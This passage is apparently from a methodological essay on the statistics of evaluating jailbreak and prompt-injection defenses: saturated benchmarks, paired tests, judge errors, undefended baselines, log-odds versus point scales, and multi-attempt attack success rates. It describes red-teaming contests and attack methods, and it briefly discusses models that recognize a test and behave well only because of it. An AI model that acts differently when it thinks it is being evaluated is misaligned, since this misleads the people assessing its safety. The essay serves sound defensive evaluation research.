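An improvement that 66 trials would reveal in the middle of the scale takes about 40 times as many when the weaker defense already stops 99% of attacks. (In terms of refusals, 50% and 27% are the earlier example of 50% and 73%.)

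Few tests are that large. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40. According to Kaur's simulations, a test with the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would detect a drop in ASR from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the figure is 18.7%. Papers comparing two defenses near the floor would therefore usually find no significant difference, whether or not the defenses differ.

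A comparison needs fewer trials if both defenses face the same items and the analyst compares the results item by item, because pairing removes the variation caused by some items being easier to attack than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a safeguard called the perturbation aggregator, which queries the model on several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote, lowered the ASR from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts. The attack succeeded only without the aggregator in 43 attempts and only with it in 15. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, gives p = 0.0003. Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a p of about 0.01. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 380 attempts per defense without pairing and about 170 with it.

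Pairing also helps near the floor, but not enough to make small tests adequate. Even in the most favorable case, where every attack that beats the stronger defense also beats the weaker one, distinguishing ASRs of 1% and 0.5% takes about 1,600 items. If the two defenses fail on unrelated items, pairing does not reduce the number of items needed. The exact paired test cannot reach the 5% level unless the defenses have different outcomes on at least six items, however many items the test contains.

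### The saturation index

With more than two defenses, one number for the whole group can help, such as the saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues calculated for their 60 benchmarks. It takes the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and asks how large the gap is compared with the expected noise:

1. Choose an effective number of items. The default is the square root of the actual number, so 400 items count as 20.
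2. Calculate the standard error of the gap, SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / effective number of items].
3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. The index is e^(−R²).

If the scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low when the index is from 0.01 to 0.3, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

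The choice of effective size matters most. Suppose the strongest of five defenses refuses 99% of 400 harmful requests and the weakest refuses 97%. With the default effective size of 20, the standard error is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the standard error is 1.0 point, R is 2.03 and the index is 0.02, which counts as low saturation.

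Akhtar and colleagues shrank the number of items because their 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the actual sizes, the largest benchmarks would have had tiny standard errors and almost no saturation, whatever their other qualities. The choice makes little difference to their aim of comparing benchmarks with each other, since the rankings under the default and the full size correlate at 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation category, so the finding that 29 of the 60 are highly or very highly saturated depends on the default.

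The default size is too pessimistic for someone choosing between defenses, because a test would need nearly 14,000 items before scores of 99% and 97% gave an index in the low category. The full size, however, is too optimistic when the tester picks the best and worst of five scores after seeing them. With five equally strong defenses and independent errors, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 2.3 standard errors through chance alone. That gives an index of around 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the defenses are equally strong. Even for two defenses chosen in advance, 99% against 97% on 400 items is a borderline result. The difference just passes the usual significance test, but an exact test on 4 failures against 12 gives p of about 0.07.

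So the index is useful for flagging suspicious benchmarks, preferably with both effective sizes, but the tester should use a paired test to decide whether two particular defenses differ. The tester also has to check where the scores lie, because the index can be just as high when the defenses are stagnant.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features correlated with saturation. Small test sets had higher saturation indices, partly because of how the index is calculated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, although only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. It is therefore doubtful that keeping test data private is enough to keep a safety test useful.

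### Attacks that never arrive

The statistics so far count each failed attack as evidence of robustness, but an attack can also fail because the agent never saw it. This happens easily in tests of indirect prompt injection.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *METAPI*, address this problem with a toolkit that turns benchmarks of ordinary agent tasks into injection tests. The toolkit records an agent doing a task and looks for places where an attacker could plausibly have put text. It then searches for an effective injection, puts it into the original environment and reruns the whole task, because agents don't always take the same route. Wang and colleagues distinguish material the agent needs for its task from material it merely comes across. An agent that has to pay a bill must read the bill, but it may never open an unrelated email, and an injection in that email would then fail against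 any defense.

An attack success rate (ASR) may be near zero because the injected text rarely reached the system. A tester can check for this by recording whether the text arrived in each run, and should report the ASR both over all runs and over only those in which it arrived. Suppose an attack never succeeds against a defense in 200 runs, but the agent opened the poisoned file in only 40. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the ASR is 1.5% over all runs, but 7.2% over those 40. The tester should count the text as having arrived even if the defense's filter then removed it, because that run still tested the defense.

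The opposite error is to count as a successful attack something that no defense should stop. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, an attacker with a legitimate role in the task must try to do something beyond that role. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so an agent that pays the new amount has done nothing wrong. A job applicant may list qualifications in a resume but may not instruct the agent to hire them. If a benchmark counts the changed bill as an attack, a good defense will have a nonzero ASR, and a defense can reach 0% only by making the agent worse at paying bills.

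### Judge errors near a bound

Judges make two kinds of error, and near the floor they have very different effects. Suppose a judge catches every real success but also marks 2% of failed attacks as successes. A true ASR of p then becomes a measured one of

0.02 + 0.98p

A perfect defense scores 2.0%, one that lets through 0.5% of attacks scores 2.5%, and one that lets through 1% scores 3.0%. The false successes also add noise, so separating 0.5% from 1% takes about 17,400 trials per defense instead of about 4,700. More trials would not help if the judge makes more errors with one defense than with another, which could happen if one produces plain refusals and the other confused or evasive answers.

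Real judges may well have error rates above 2%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first dataset as successes and 3.9% in the second. Mu notes that the researchers who designed JADES also created the first dataset, which may have favored it. But the second dataset leaves out refusals, so most of its responses are ambiguous. In a test near the floor, most responses are refusals, which are much easier to judge, so the error rate there is probably lower.

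False successes matter most when the measured ASR is low, but they are also easy to fix then because there are few responses to check. An ASR of 3% on 500 prompts leaves 15 responses counted as successes, and a person can read them all, as Nasr and colleagues did with the successes of their adaptive attacks.

Missed successes are harder to deal with because they are mixed in with hundreds of apparent failures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one of the researchers labeled 618 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had identified only 69% of the responses that the researcher considered successful attacks. Most of the sample was difficult for the judge, so it probably identifies a higher share overall. But if a judge did miss 31% of successes, zero judged successes in 130 trials would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 3.3% rather than 2.3%.

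A judge model may also refuse to rate a response. The judge in that experiment declined to rate 240 of about 8,000 responses, and a second model rated 167 of them as successful attacks. Counting the judge's refusals as failed attacks would have underestimated the ASR by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards. The judge also changed its verdict 4.7% of the time when it received exactly the same prompt twice.

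Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge behind the four zeros in Bhatti and Vaddina's dataset, and it was also the model under attack in 60 of the 130 episodes. Across the dataset, it found successful attacks in 26% of the episodes that targeted it and 57.5% of those that targeted other models. It may have been the safest model, or it may have judged itself leniently; a second judge could settle which.

### Models that recognize the attack or the test

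If a model recognizes an injection and ignores it, the attack fails, but the defense may not be the reason. Bhatti and Vaddina found no blocked connections or permission errors in the 520 defended episodes, and so no sign that anything had mechanically enforced the four policies. The models did flag the malicious content more often, in up to 99% of episodes under one setting, compared with 15% of matched undefended episodes. The policies may therefore have worked mainly by making the models more likely to treat content as malicious.

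That kind of protection can depend heavily on how the attack looks. When the attacker could choose existing attack texts to suit the model, GPT-5.4's rate of flagging undefended attacks fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. Nobody tried this against the four policies, so it isn't clear whether they would still score zero.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, its behavior in the test may be weak evidence of its behavior in use. Kaur adds that if the model identifies the test once and then follows one strategy throughout, a thousand prompts are not a thousand independent trials. The results mostly reflect that single judgment, so a larger test adds much less evidence than formulas for independent trials suggest.

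Transcripts can help detect either kind of recognition, since models sometimes mention their suspicions. But if a model mentions none, that is only weak evidence that it had none. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that they could measure only the recognition a model expressed.

### An undefended baseline

A tester can detect several of these problems at once by running the same attack without the defense. If the attack still fails, there was nothing for the defense to stop. This baseline has to match the defended runs closely, as the loss of 120 of the 130 episodes shows.

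The baseline also puts a change of attack into perspective. The researchers behind *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards on the Vicuna model with two kinds of attack. One was a genetic search that recombined sentences from a fixed pool. In the other, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts, with about a thirtieth as many tries. Each figure is the share of 300 searches that ended in a successful attack:

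| Safeguard | ASR with genetic search | ASR with rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

Anyone who saw only the genetic search results would choose the guard model and reject the system prompt. With the rewriting attacker, the guard's ASR rises from 3% to 19%. The undefended model's ASR under this attack is only 22%, so the guard may have contributed almost nothing. The system prompt, which had no visible effect on the genetic search, does best here. The guard's near-zero ASR under the first attack was a poor guide to its ASR under the second, even though the second attack was weaker against the undefended model.

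Block rates also need a baseline. On Llama-2, a better-trained target, a probe that reads the model's internal activations blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%). But outcomes were almost the same with no defense, so most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The defended and undefended models should face the same attack effort. In this experiment, each defended genetic search continued from the best prompts of the undefended search, so the attacker had more tries against the defended model. That probably explains why the ASR was slightly higher with the system prompt (75%) than without it. The effect was much larger on Llama-2, where the ASR was 50% with the perturbation aggregator and 15% with no defense. Most of that gap came from better prompts, since the prompts from the aggregator's search also worked 42% of the time on the undefended model. Only running the same prompts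 on both versions could show this.

### A repeat run of the same attack

An attack with random steps gives somewhat different results each time. Rerunning the same attack on the same system shows how much the results vary, which the tester needs to know before interpreting a gap between defenses.

Small choices in setup can also change the measured ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable software settings, varying details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The share of goals that the attack reached at some point in its search ranged from 71% to 85%. A published ASR from another laboratory could easily differ from a new one by that much even if the defenses were the same.

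Repeat runs are especially important when checking whether two defenses fail on the same requests, which matters to anyone who wants to combine them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measures this with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 if two safeguards fail on exactly the same requests and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Leaving out the guard model, pairs of safeguards on Vicuna had coefficients between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the attack on the undefended model had an average coefficient of 0.62, so the safeguards' coefficients are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. Some requests are easier to attack than others, and this alone makes any two sets of results similar.

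Repeating the run on the undefended model once may not be enough. On Llama-2, the first two runs had a coefficient of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, so a few changed outcomes changed the coefficient substantially.

The phi coefficient becomes useless when a defense blocks nearly everything. If two defenses fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and both fail on a share p₁₂, then

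phi = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one defense never fails, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the coefficient is undefined. If it rarely fails, the coefficient is defined but can hardly rise above zero. With failure rates of 3% and 74%, phi cannot exceed 0.10, even if every request that gets past the stronger defense also gets past the weaker one. The guard model's coefficients with the other six safeguards ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. Because the guard failed so seldom, these low values are almost no evidence of whether its weaknesses differ from those of the other safeguards. A reader unaware of the limit might take them as proof that the weaknesses do differ and that the guard is an ideal partner for the rest.

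### What a clean result can support

Suppose that a defense has passed all these checks and still has zero successes against it. How much this proves depends on the failure rate that the tester is worried about. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the true ASR is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n independent trials multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

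With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the odds fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, which is substantial evidence. With p = 0.1%, they fall by less than a quarter. The number of trials required grows in proportion as the failure gets rarer:

| Aim of the clean result | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a defense with ASR p passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
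| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to rule out fairly common failures. To rule out rare ones, the tester needs far more trials or must extrapolate from more frequent failures, which requires further assumptions. Kaur recommends stating the upper bound in any case. For zero successes in 520 trials, that bound is 0.57%.

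If two defenses both have no failures on a test, that is only weak evidence that they are equally effective. Suppose one has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.1% and the other 0.01%. On a test of 520 independent prompts, there is about a 56% chance that neither defense fails, in which case the test would not reveal the tenfold difference between them.

Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed. The strength of the evidence from each trial depends on how well the attack separates weak defenses from strong ones. If an attack breaks 90% of weak defenses and 10% of strong ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the defense is weak rather than strong by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of weak defenses and 85% of strong ones,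 five failures in a row are slightly weaker evidence than that single failure. Testers can estimate the rate for weak defenses by running the attack on a system known to be vulnerable, which Kaur calls a positive control. The rate for strong defenses is harder to estimate because it requires a system known to be safe.

These calculations apply only to attacks like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely than this result suggests. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without some evidence that the benchmarks resemble real attacks, zero successes on a benchmark put no upper limit on the ASR in use.

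## Comparing improvements that start from different baselines

Researchers often test a mitigation, such as a new system prompt or a round of safety training, on several models and report that it helps model A more than model B. If the models started with different attack success rates (ASRs), that claim can be true on one scale and false on another, even when every rate is measured exactly.

### One mitigation on three models

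Suppose a mitigation lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by exactly 1 on every model. On the logistic curve, that is one unit of robustness each time. Model A starts with an ASR per attempt of 50%, model B with 95% and model C with 2%:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Drop in points | Relative reduction in ASR | Relative increase in attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% | 23 | 46% | 46% |
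| B | 95% | 87% | 7.5 | 8% | 150% |
| C | 2% | 0.7% | 1.3 | 63% | 1.3% |

In percentage points, A improves most and C least. By relative reduction in attack success rate, C improves most and B least. By relative increase in the share of attacks stopped, B improves most. In log-odds, all three models improve equally.

The drop in points is larger where the curve is steeper at the starting ASR. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, gives the usual approximation, in which a small shift on the underlying scale changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for A, 0.048 for B and 0.020 for C. The approximation is inaccurate for a shift as large as one unit, but it ranks the three drops correctly.

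Published results can be just as ambiguous. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security vendor's test of 15 models, spreading attacks over a conversation instead of making them in a single message raised GPT-5.4's ASR from 2.74% to 24.68% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 18.10% to 73.35%. Gemini's ASR rose much more in percentage points (55 against 22), but GPT-5.4's rose much more as a ratio (ninefold against fourfold). The increases in log-odds are nearly equal, at 2.45 for GPT-5.4 and 2.52 for Gemini.

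A high starting ASR can also make a mitigation look weak. *SafeGEO* (2026) tests attacks that push a chosen item up an AI agent's recommendations. One mitigation made the item less likely to reach the top three with every model, but mitigations generally changed the results less for Devstral Small 2 than for Gemma and Qwen. The paper attributes this to Devstral's score already being near the ceiling, but lack of room can't be the reason, since a score near 100% can fall a long way. More likely, the attacks are so strong against Devstral that most still succeed after a real gain in robustness, as with model B. The mitigations may also protect Devstral less.

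### Interactions that depend on the scale

Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The claim that a mitigation helps model A more than model B is a claim about an interaction between mitigation and model, and psychologists have long known that such claims can depend on the scale of measurement.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further in one condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster there, because recall is only an indirect measure of the information left in memory. Loftus drew four possible rising curves relating recall to stored information. On two of the curves, people forget faster in that condition. On the third they forget equally fast in both, and on the fourth they forget more slowly.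 ASR is an indirect measure of robustness in the same way that recall is an indirect measure of stored information.

If we know only that the curve preserves order, we can draw a firm conclusion only from a crossover interaction. Loftus adds that knowing the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because it bends upward in one part and downward in another. For defenses, a crossover can occur when a mitigation lowers one model's ASR and raises another's, or when one model starts with the higher ASR and finishes with the lower. If A goes from 60% to 20% and B from 50% to 30%, then A starts above B and ends below it on every scale that preserves order, so A's improvement is larger on all of them. In the worked example, the three models' ranges don't overlap, so their ranking by improvement can change with the scale.

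*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports a crossover of the first form. It analyzes 6,830 prompt injection attempts on 13 models, in which the attacker planted text either in a tool's schema (its formal description) or in data. Some models were more vulnerable to text in the schema, and others to text in data. Including this interaction in a logistic model greatly improved the fit, but that test applies only to log-odds. The finding holds on other scales because the direction of the difference changes between models. The Cisco results include a similar case, in which the longer attacks lowered the ASR of Amazon's Nova Lite by 35 points.

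With at least three models and three strengths of mitigation, the data can rule out a common effect even when no ranking reverses. Here are some hypothetical numbers from Loftus, relabeled as ASRs:

| Model | No mitigation | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Q | 65% | 50% | 45% |
| R | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Suppose that on some scale each score is the sum of the model's vulnerability and the mitigation's effect. P with mild mitigation scores above Q with none, and Q with strong mitigation scores above R with mild. If we add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, P with strong mitigation must score above R with none. But P scores 50% in that comparison and R scores 55%, so no such scale exists, and the mitigation must affect the models differently. Loftus calls this test double cancellation. With real data, sampling error could easily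 produce a 5-point violation.

Most published interactions would not pass such tests. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal, almost half of them by eye. Only four were clear crossovers. In 42 others, one factor seemed to have no effect in one of the conditions. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these borderline, and warn researchers not to create them by including a condition that is too easy or too hard. An ASR of 100% both before and after a mitigation is weak evidence that the mitigation does nothing for that model.

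*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the argument to a general rule that, in comparisons with two factors at two levels each, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. For models A and C, the average difference between the models is 37 points, the average effect of the mitigation is 12, and the interaction (half the difference between the two drops) is 11. The interaction is the smallest of the three, so by this rule it is uninterpretable.

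Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that there is a single proper scale for researchers to find and use, because each level of explanation, down to the firing of neurons, may have its own. They suggest trying several plausible scales or arranging for the groups to start at the same level. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), which is about detecting duplicates rather than safety, uses several scales to estimate how much of a benchmark gain fails to carry over to real data. The loss is 78.5% when the gain is measured in points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as a share of errors removed. Most of the gain is therefore lost on all three scales, but the amount is uncertain.

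Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interactions stated only in terms of observed scores. "The mitigation prevented more successful attacks per hundred on A than on C" is true whatever the shape of the curve relating robustness to observed scores, but it doesn't establish that the mitigation improved A's robustness more than C's.

### Logistic and censored regression

An analyst who wants a single figure for a mitigation's effect usually fits a regression, which also requires choosing a scale. Logistic regression uses log-odds. It fits a baseline for each model and adds the mitigation's effect, so in the worked example it would estimate that effect as −1 and find no interaction between model and mitigation.

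If the analyst estimates a separate effect for each model, a model with no successful attacks after the mitigation gets an effect of minus infinity. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which fits a straight line to the log-odds of ASR, avoids this by replacing zero successes with half a success. This substitution is reasonable for a trend across many scores, but risky for a single comparison. If model C goes from 2% to no successes, its log-odds appear to fall by 0.7 if the second test had 50 trials and by 3.0 if it had 500. The larger test does rule out more of the higher success rates, but both figures depend mainly on the number of trials.

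Logistic regression also assumes that the ASR can come arbitrarily close to 0% and 100%. If the judge marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, the measured ASR of model C goes from 4.0% to 2.7%, and its log-odds fall by only 0.38, while model A's still fall by 0.97. In the regression, the mitigation would then appear to work two and a half times as well on A, although the whole difference comes from the judge's errors.

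Pooling attacks of different difficulty causes a similar error. Suppose half the prompts succeed 90% of the time against a model and half succeed 10% of the time, so the overall ASR is 50%. A mitigation that lowers the log-odds by 1 on every prompt reduces the overall ASR to 40%, compared with 27% for model A. The pooled log-odds fall by only 0.39. Giving each prompt its own baseline in the regression largely corrects this, if there are enough attempts per prompt.

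Censored regression, often called Tobit regression after the economist James Tobin, instead assumes that an underlying quantity changes linearly, with normally distributed errors, and that the test cannot record values beyond certain limits. The model uses the exact value of an observation inside the limits. For an observation at a limit, it uses only the probability that the underlying value lies at or beyond that limit.

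Tobit regression suits scores with an artificial cap. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of responses on a scale that stops at 10, even though some responses that get a 10 are worse than others. If a mitigation lowers the underlying average from 12 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the average score falls only from 9.8 to 9.2. Tobit regression can recover the full drop of 2 if its assumptions hold, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution above 10, where there are no data to check it.

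Tobit regression is usually a poor choice for ASRs. A probability cannot be negative, so an ASR of 0% cannot stand for a lower rate that the test failed to record. The method also assumes that equal improvements produce equal drops in points right up to the limit, whereas on the logistic curve the drops shrink near the limit. None of the six rates in the worked example is 0% or 100%, so Tobit regression would give the same drops as ordinary linear regression. These are 23, 7.5 and 1.3 points, which would suggest that the mitigation helps A most.

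### The Resilience Gap

The same problem affects comparisons of how much an attack weakens different systems. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the Resilience Gap for the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

Both rates come from the same harmful requests, first stated plainly and then wrapped in jailbreaks, and the same judge scores the responses. The gap therefore measures how much the jailbreaks add to a system's existing failures. In the first version of the benchmark, the average safe-response rate of 39 text systems fell from 79.89% without jailbreaks to 60.07% with them, a gap of 19.8 points.

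Because the gap is measured in percentage points, it depends heavily on the baseline. If we reverse the worked example so that an attack adds 1 to the log-odds of an unsafe response, a system with a baseline unsafe rate of 0.7% has a gap of 1.3 points, one with 27% has a gap of 23, and one with 87% has a gap of 7.5. Ranking systems by this gap alone would favor the system that fails 87% of plain requests over the one that fails 27%. The gap can also be zero when equal numbers of responses change in each direction, so Goel and colleagues propose counting how many responses become unsafe under attack and how many become safe.

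Version 1.0 of the benchmark reports the gap for 11 types of harm. These five include the largest and smallest gaps; the last column, which is not part of the benchmark, converts each change to log-odds:

| Type of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 2.54 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 1.75 |
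| Nonviolent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 0.97 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 1.15 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −0.17 |

Nonviolent crimes have a larger gap than child sexual exploitation in percentage points but a smaller one in log-odds. Across all 11 types, those with lower baselines tend to have larger gaps (r = −0.91). Maple and colleagues caution that types with high baselines have less room to get worse. This limit seems unlikely to explain much of the correlation, because a baseline of 20% leaves 80 points of room. If the attacks had added 1 to the log-odds of every type, the rate for sexual content would have risen by 21 points and the rate for violent crimes by only 2.6.

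The attacks brought all 11 types to roughly the same rate, between 14.78% and 22.66%, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the baselines. Part of the correlation is also an artifact, because a baseline that is too high by chance makes the gap too small by the same amount.

When the baseline is close to zero, points have the advantage of being less sensitive than log-odds to a few responses. The baseline for violent crimes rests on only three unsafe responses. If there had been one or five instead, the gap would have been similar, at 16.1 or 14.1 points, but the change in log-odds would have been 3.6 or 2.0.

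The benchmark's grades use another scale, the ratio of a system's unsafe rate to that of a reference system. Suppose the reference rate is 10%. A system that goes from 2% to 8% under attack drops from "Very Good" to "Good", while one that goes from 20% to 26% stays at "Fair", although both rates rise by 6 points. Readers can calculate any of these measures from the two original rates, so a report should always include both.

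### Which scale suits which decision

Deployment decisions depend on absolute risk. Per 1,000 attacks, the mitigation in the worked example prevents about 231 successes on model A, 75 on B and 13 on C. If all three models face the same number of equally serious attacks, a company that can protect only one should choose A. If C faces twenty times as many attacks as A, protecting C prevents slightly more successes than protecting A. The company must also consider the remaining risk, because B still fails 87% of the time and may be unfit for release however much the mitigation helped. Goel and colleagues warn that their own grades are not a risk assessment, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

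Log-odds are better for judging how strong a mechanism is, for example when deciding which kind of safety training to develop further, because they make it possible to recognize the same improvement in models with very different baselines. They also treat the two ends of the scale alike, since a given step in log-odds multiplies the success rate by roughly the same factor anywhere near the floor, and does the same to the failure rate near the ceiling. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) plots the log-odds of ASR against the attacker's computing power and points out that a straight line on such a plot means a power law in the success rate near 0% and in the failure rate near 100%.

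But some mechanisms have a constant effect on a scale other than log-odds. Suppose a separate filter catches 63% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever model it protects. It would cut the ASR of A to 18.5%, of B to 35% and of C to 0.74%. The relative reduction is the same for all three, but the log-odds fall by 1.5, 3.6 and 1.0 respectively. An analyst who used log-odds would think the filter worked far better on B. For a filter that works independently of the model, the relative reduction in ASR is the better measure.

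A common objection to log-odds is that they exaggerate trivial differences near zero. On a log-odds scale, lowering an ASR from 0.01% to 0.0037% counts as much as lowering it from 50% to 27%, although it prevents only about 6 successes per 100,000 attacks. This objection is often right about deployment, and it is a good reason not to choose a product by log-odds alone. It is weaker if attackers can automate their attempts, because at 10 million attempts a year the same improvement prevents about 630 successes.

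Log-odds are also very sensitive to individual results when the success rate is near zero. In a test of 500 attempts, going from one success to two raises the log-odds by 0.7, while going from 250 to 251 raises them by 0.008. One mistake by the judge can therefore look like a large change in robustness, so a log-odds difference near the floor means little without its confidence interval and the number of successes.

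## Varying the number of attempts

When two defenses both stop every attack in a test, the tester has to change the test to tell them apart, because rescaling the scores can't. The simplest change is to give the attacker a different number of tries at each harmful goal. Allowing more tries raises attack success rates that sit at the floor, near 0%, while allowing fewer lowers rates that sit at the ceiling, near 100%.

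### How repeated attempts move the score

If every try at a goal succeeds independently with the same probability p, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| ASR per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

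With one attempt, the first three defenses are within a percentage point of each other, just above the floor. With 100 attempts, they score about 1%, 10% and 63%, but the last two defenses are close to the ceiling. No single number of attempts in the table clearly separates all five. A defense scores near 50% when the number of attempts, k, is about 0.7/p, where p is the per-attempt attack success rate (ASR), so a tester who roughly knows p can choose k accordingly.

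Making more attempts per goal can reduce the number of goals a test needs, which helps because goals are scarce in most safety datasets, but it doesn't reduce the total number of attempts. With one attempt per goal, telling an ASR of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 goals per defense, as in the earlier table. With 138 attempts per goal, which spreads these two defenses furthest apart, they score 75% and 50%, and 55 goals per defense are enough. The total rises from about 4,700 to about 7,600 attempts per defense because the score records only whether any of the 138 attempts worked. The calculation assumes that all goals are equally hard. Real goals vary in difficulty, so a real test needs more of them.

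### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

A very large number of attempts can leave every model in a comparison tied at the ceiling. This happened in a public contest in March and April 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their deployment rules, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Participants elicited every target behavior from every model, so all 22 models tied at 100%. The researchers instead compared them by the share of user sessions that ended in a violation, which was 12.7% overall.

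A later contest had a similar result. Gray Swan reports that participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. But the ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark consists of 4,700 attacks that succeeded in the 2025 contest. It was run on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per behavior, the attacks caused violations on 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate was nearly 100% for most models. The formula predicts an increase of about this size, since a 20% chance per attempt becomes 89% within ten attempts. The benchmark could therefore distinguish models at one query but could do little to distinguish them at ten. Because all of these attacks had worked before, the rates describe a stronger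 attacker than is typical.

Newer models have ASRs closer to the floor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Anthropic model's ASR on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, while rivals had rates as high as 92%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's ASR was 0.1% with one attempt and stayed near zero with 100. These figures may not be comparable with older ones, because Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark, according to a companion page, *Gray Swan*.

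If a model's ASR is still near zero after 100 attempts, a few more won't help much, and the attacks themselves have to change. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly saturated it. On the new benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 has an ASR of 0.5% with one attempt and Claude Opus 5 has 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the rates are 5.5% and 2.0%, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports. The gap grows from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, although the ratio hardly changes.

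### Calculating the score from stored attempts

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each value of k. Suppose that s of M stored attempts at a goal succeeded. If we pick k of the M at random, the chance of picking at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average of this over all goals is the success rate within k attempts. With 3 successes in 100 stored attempts, the chance for k = 10 is 27.3%. If fewer than k of the stored attempts failed, every selection includes a success and the result is 100%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this estimator is unbiased but works only when k is no larger than M.

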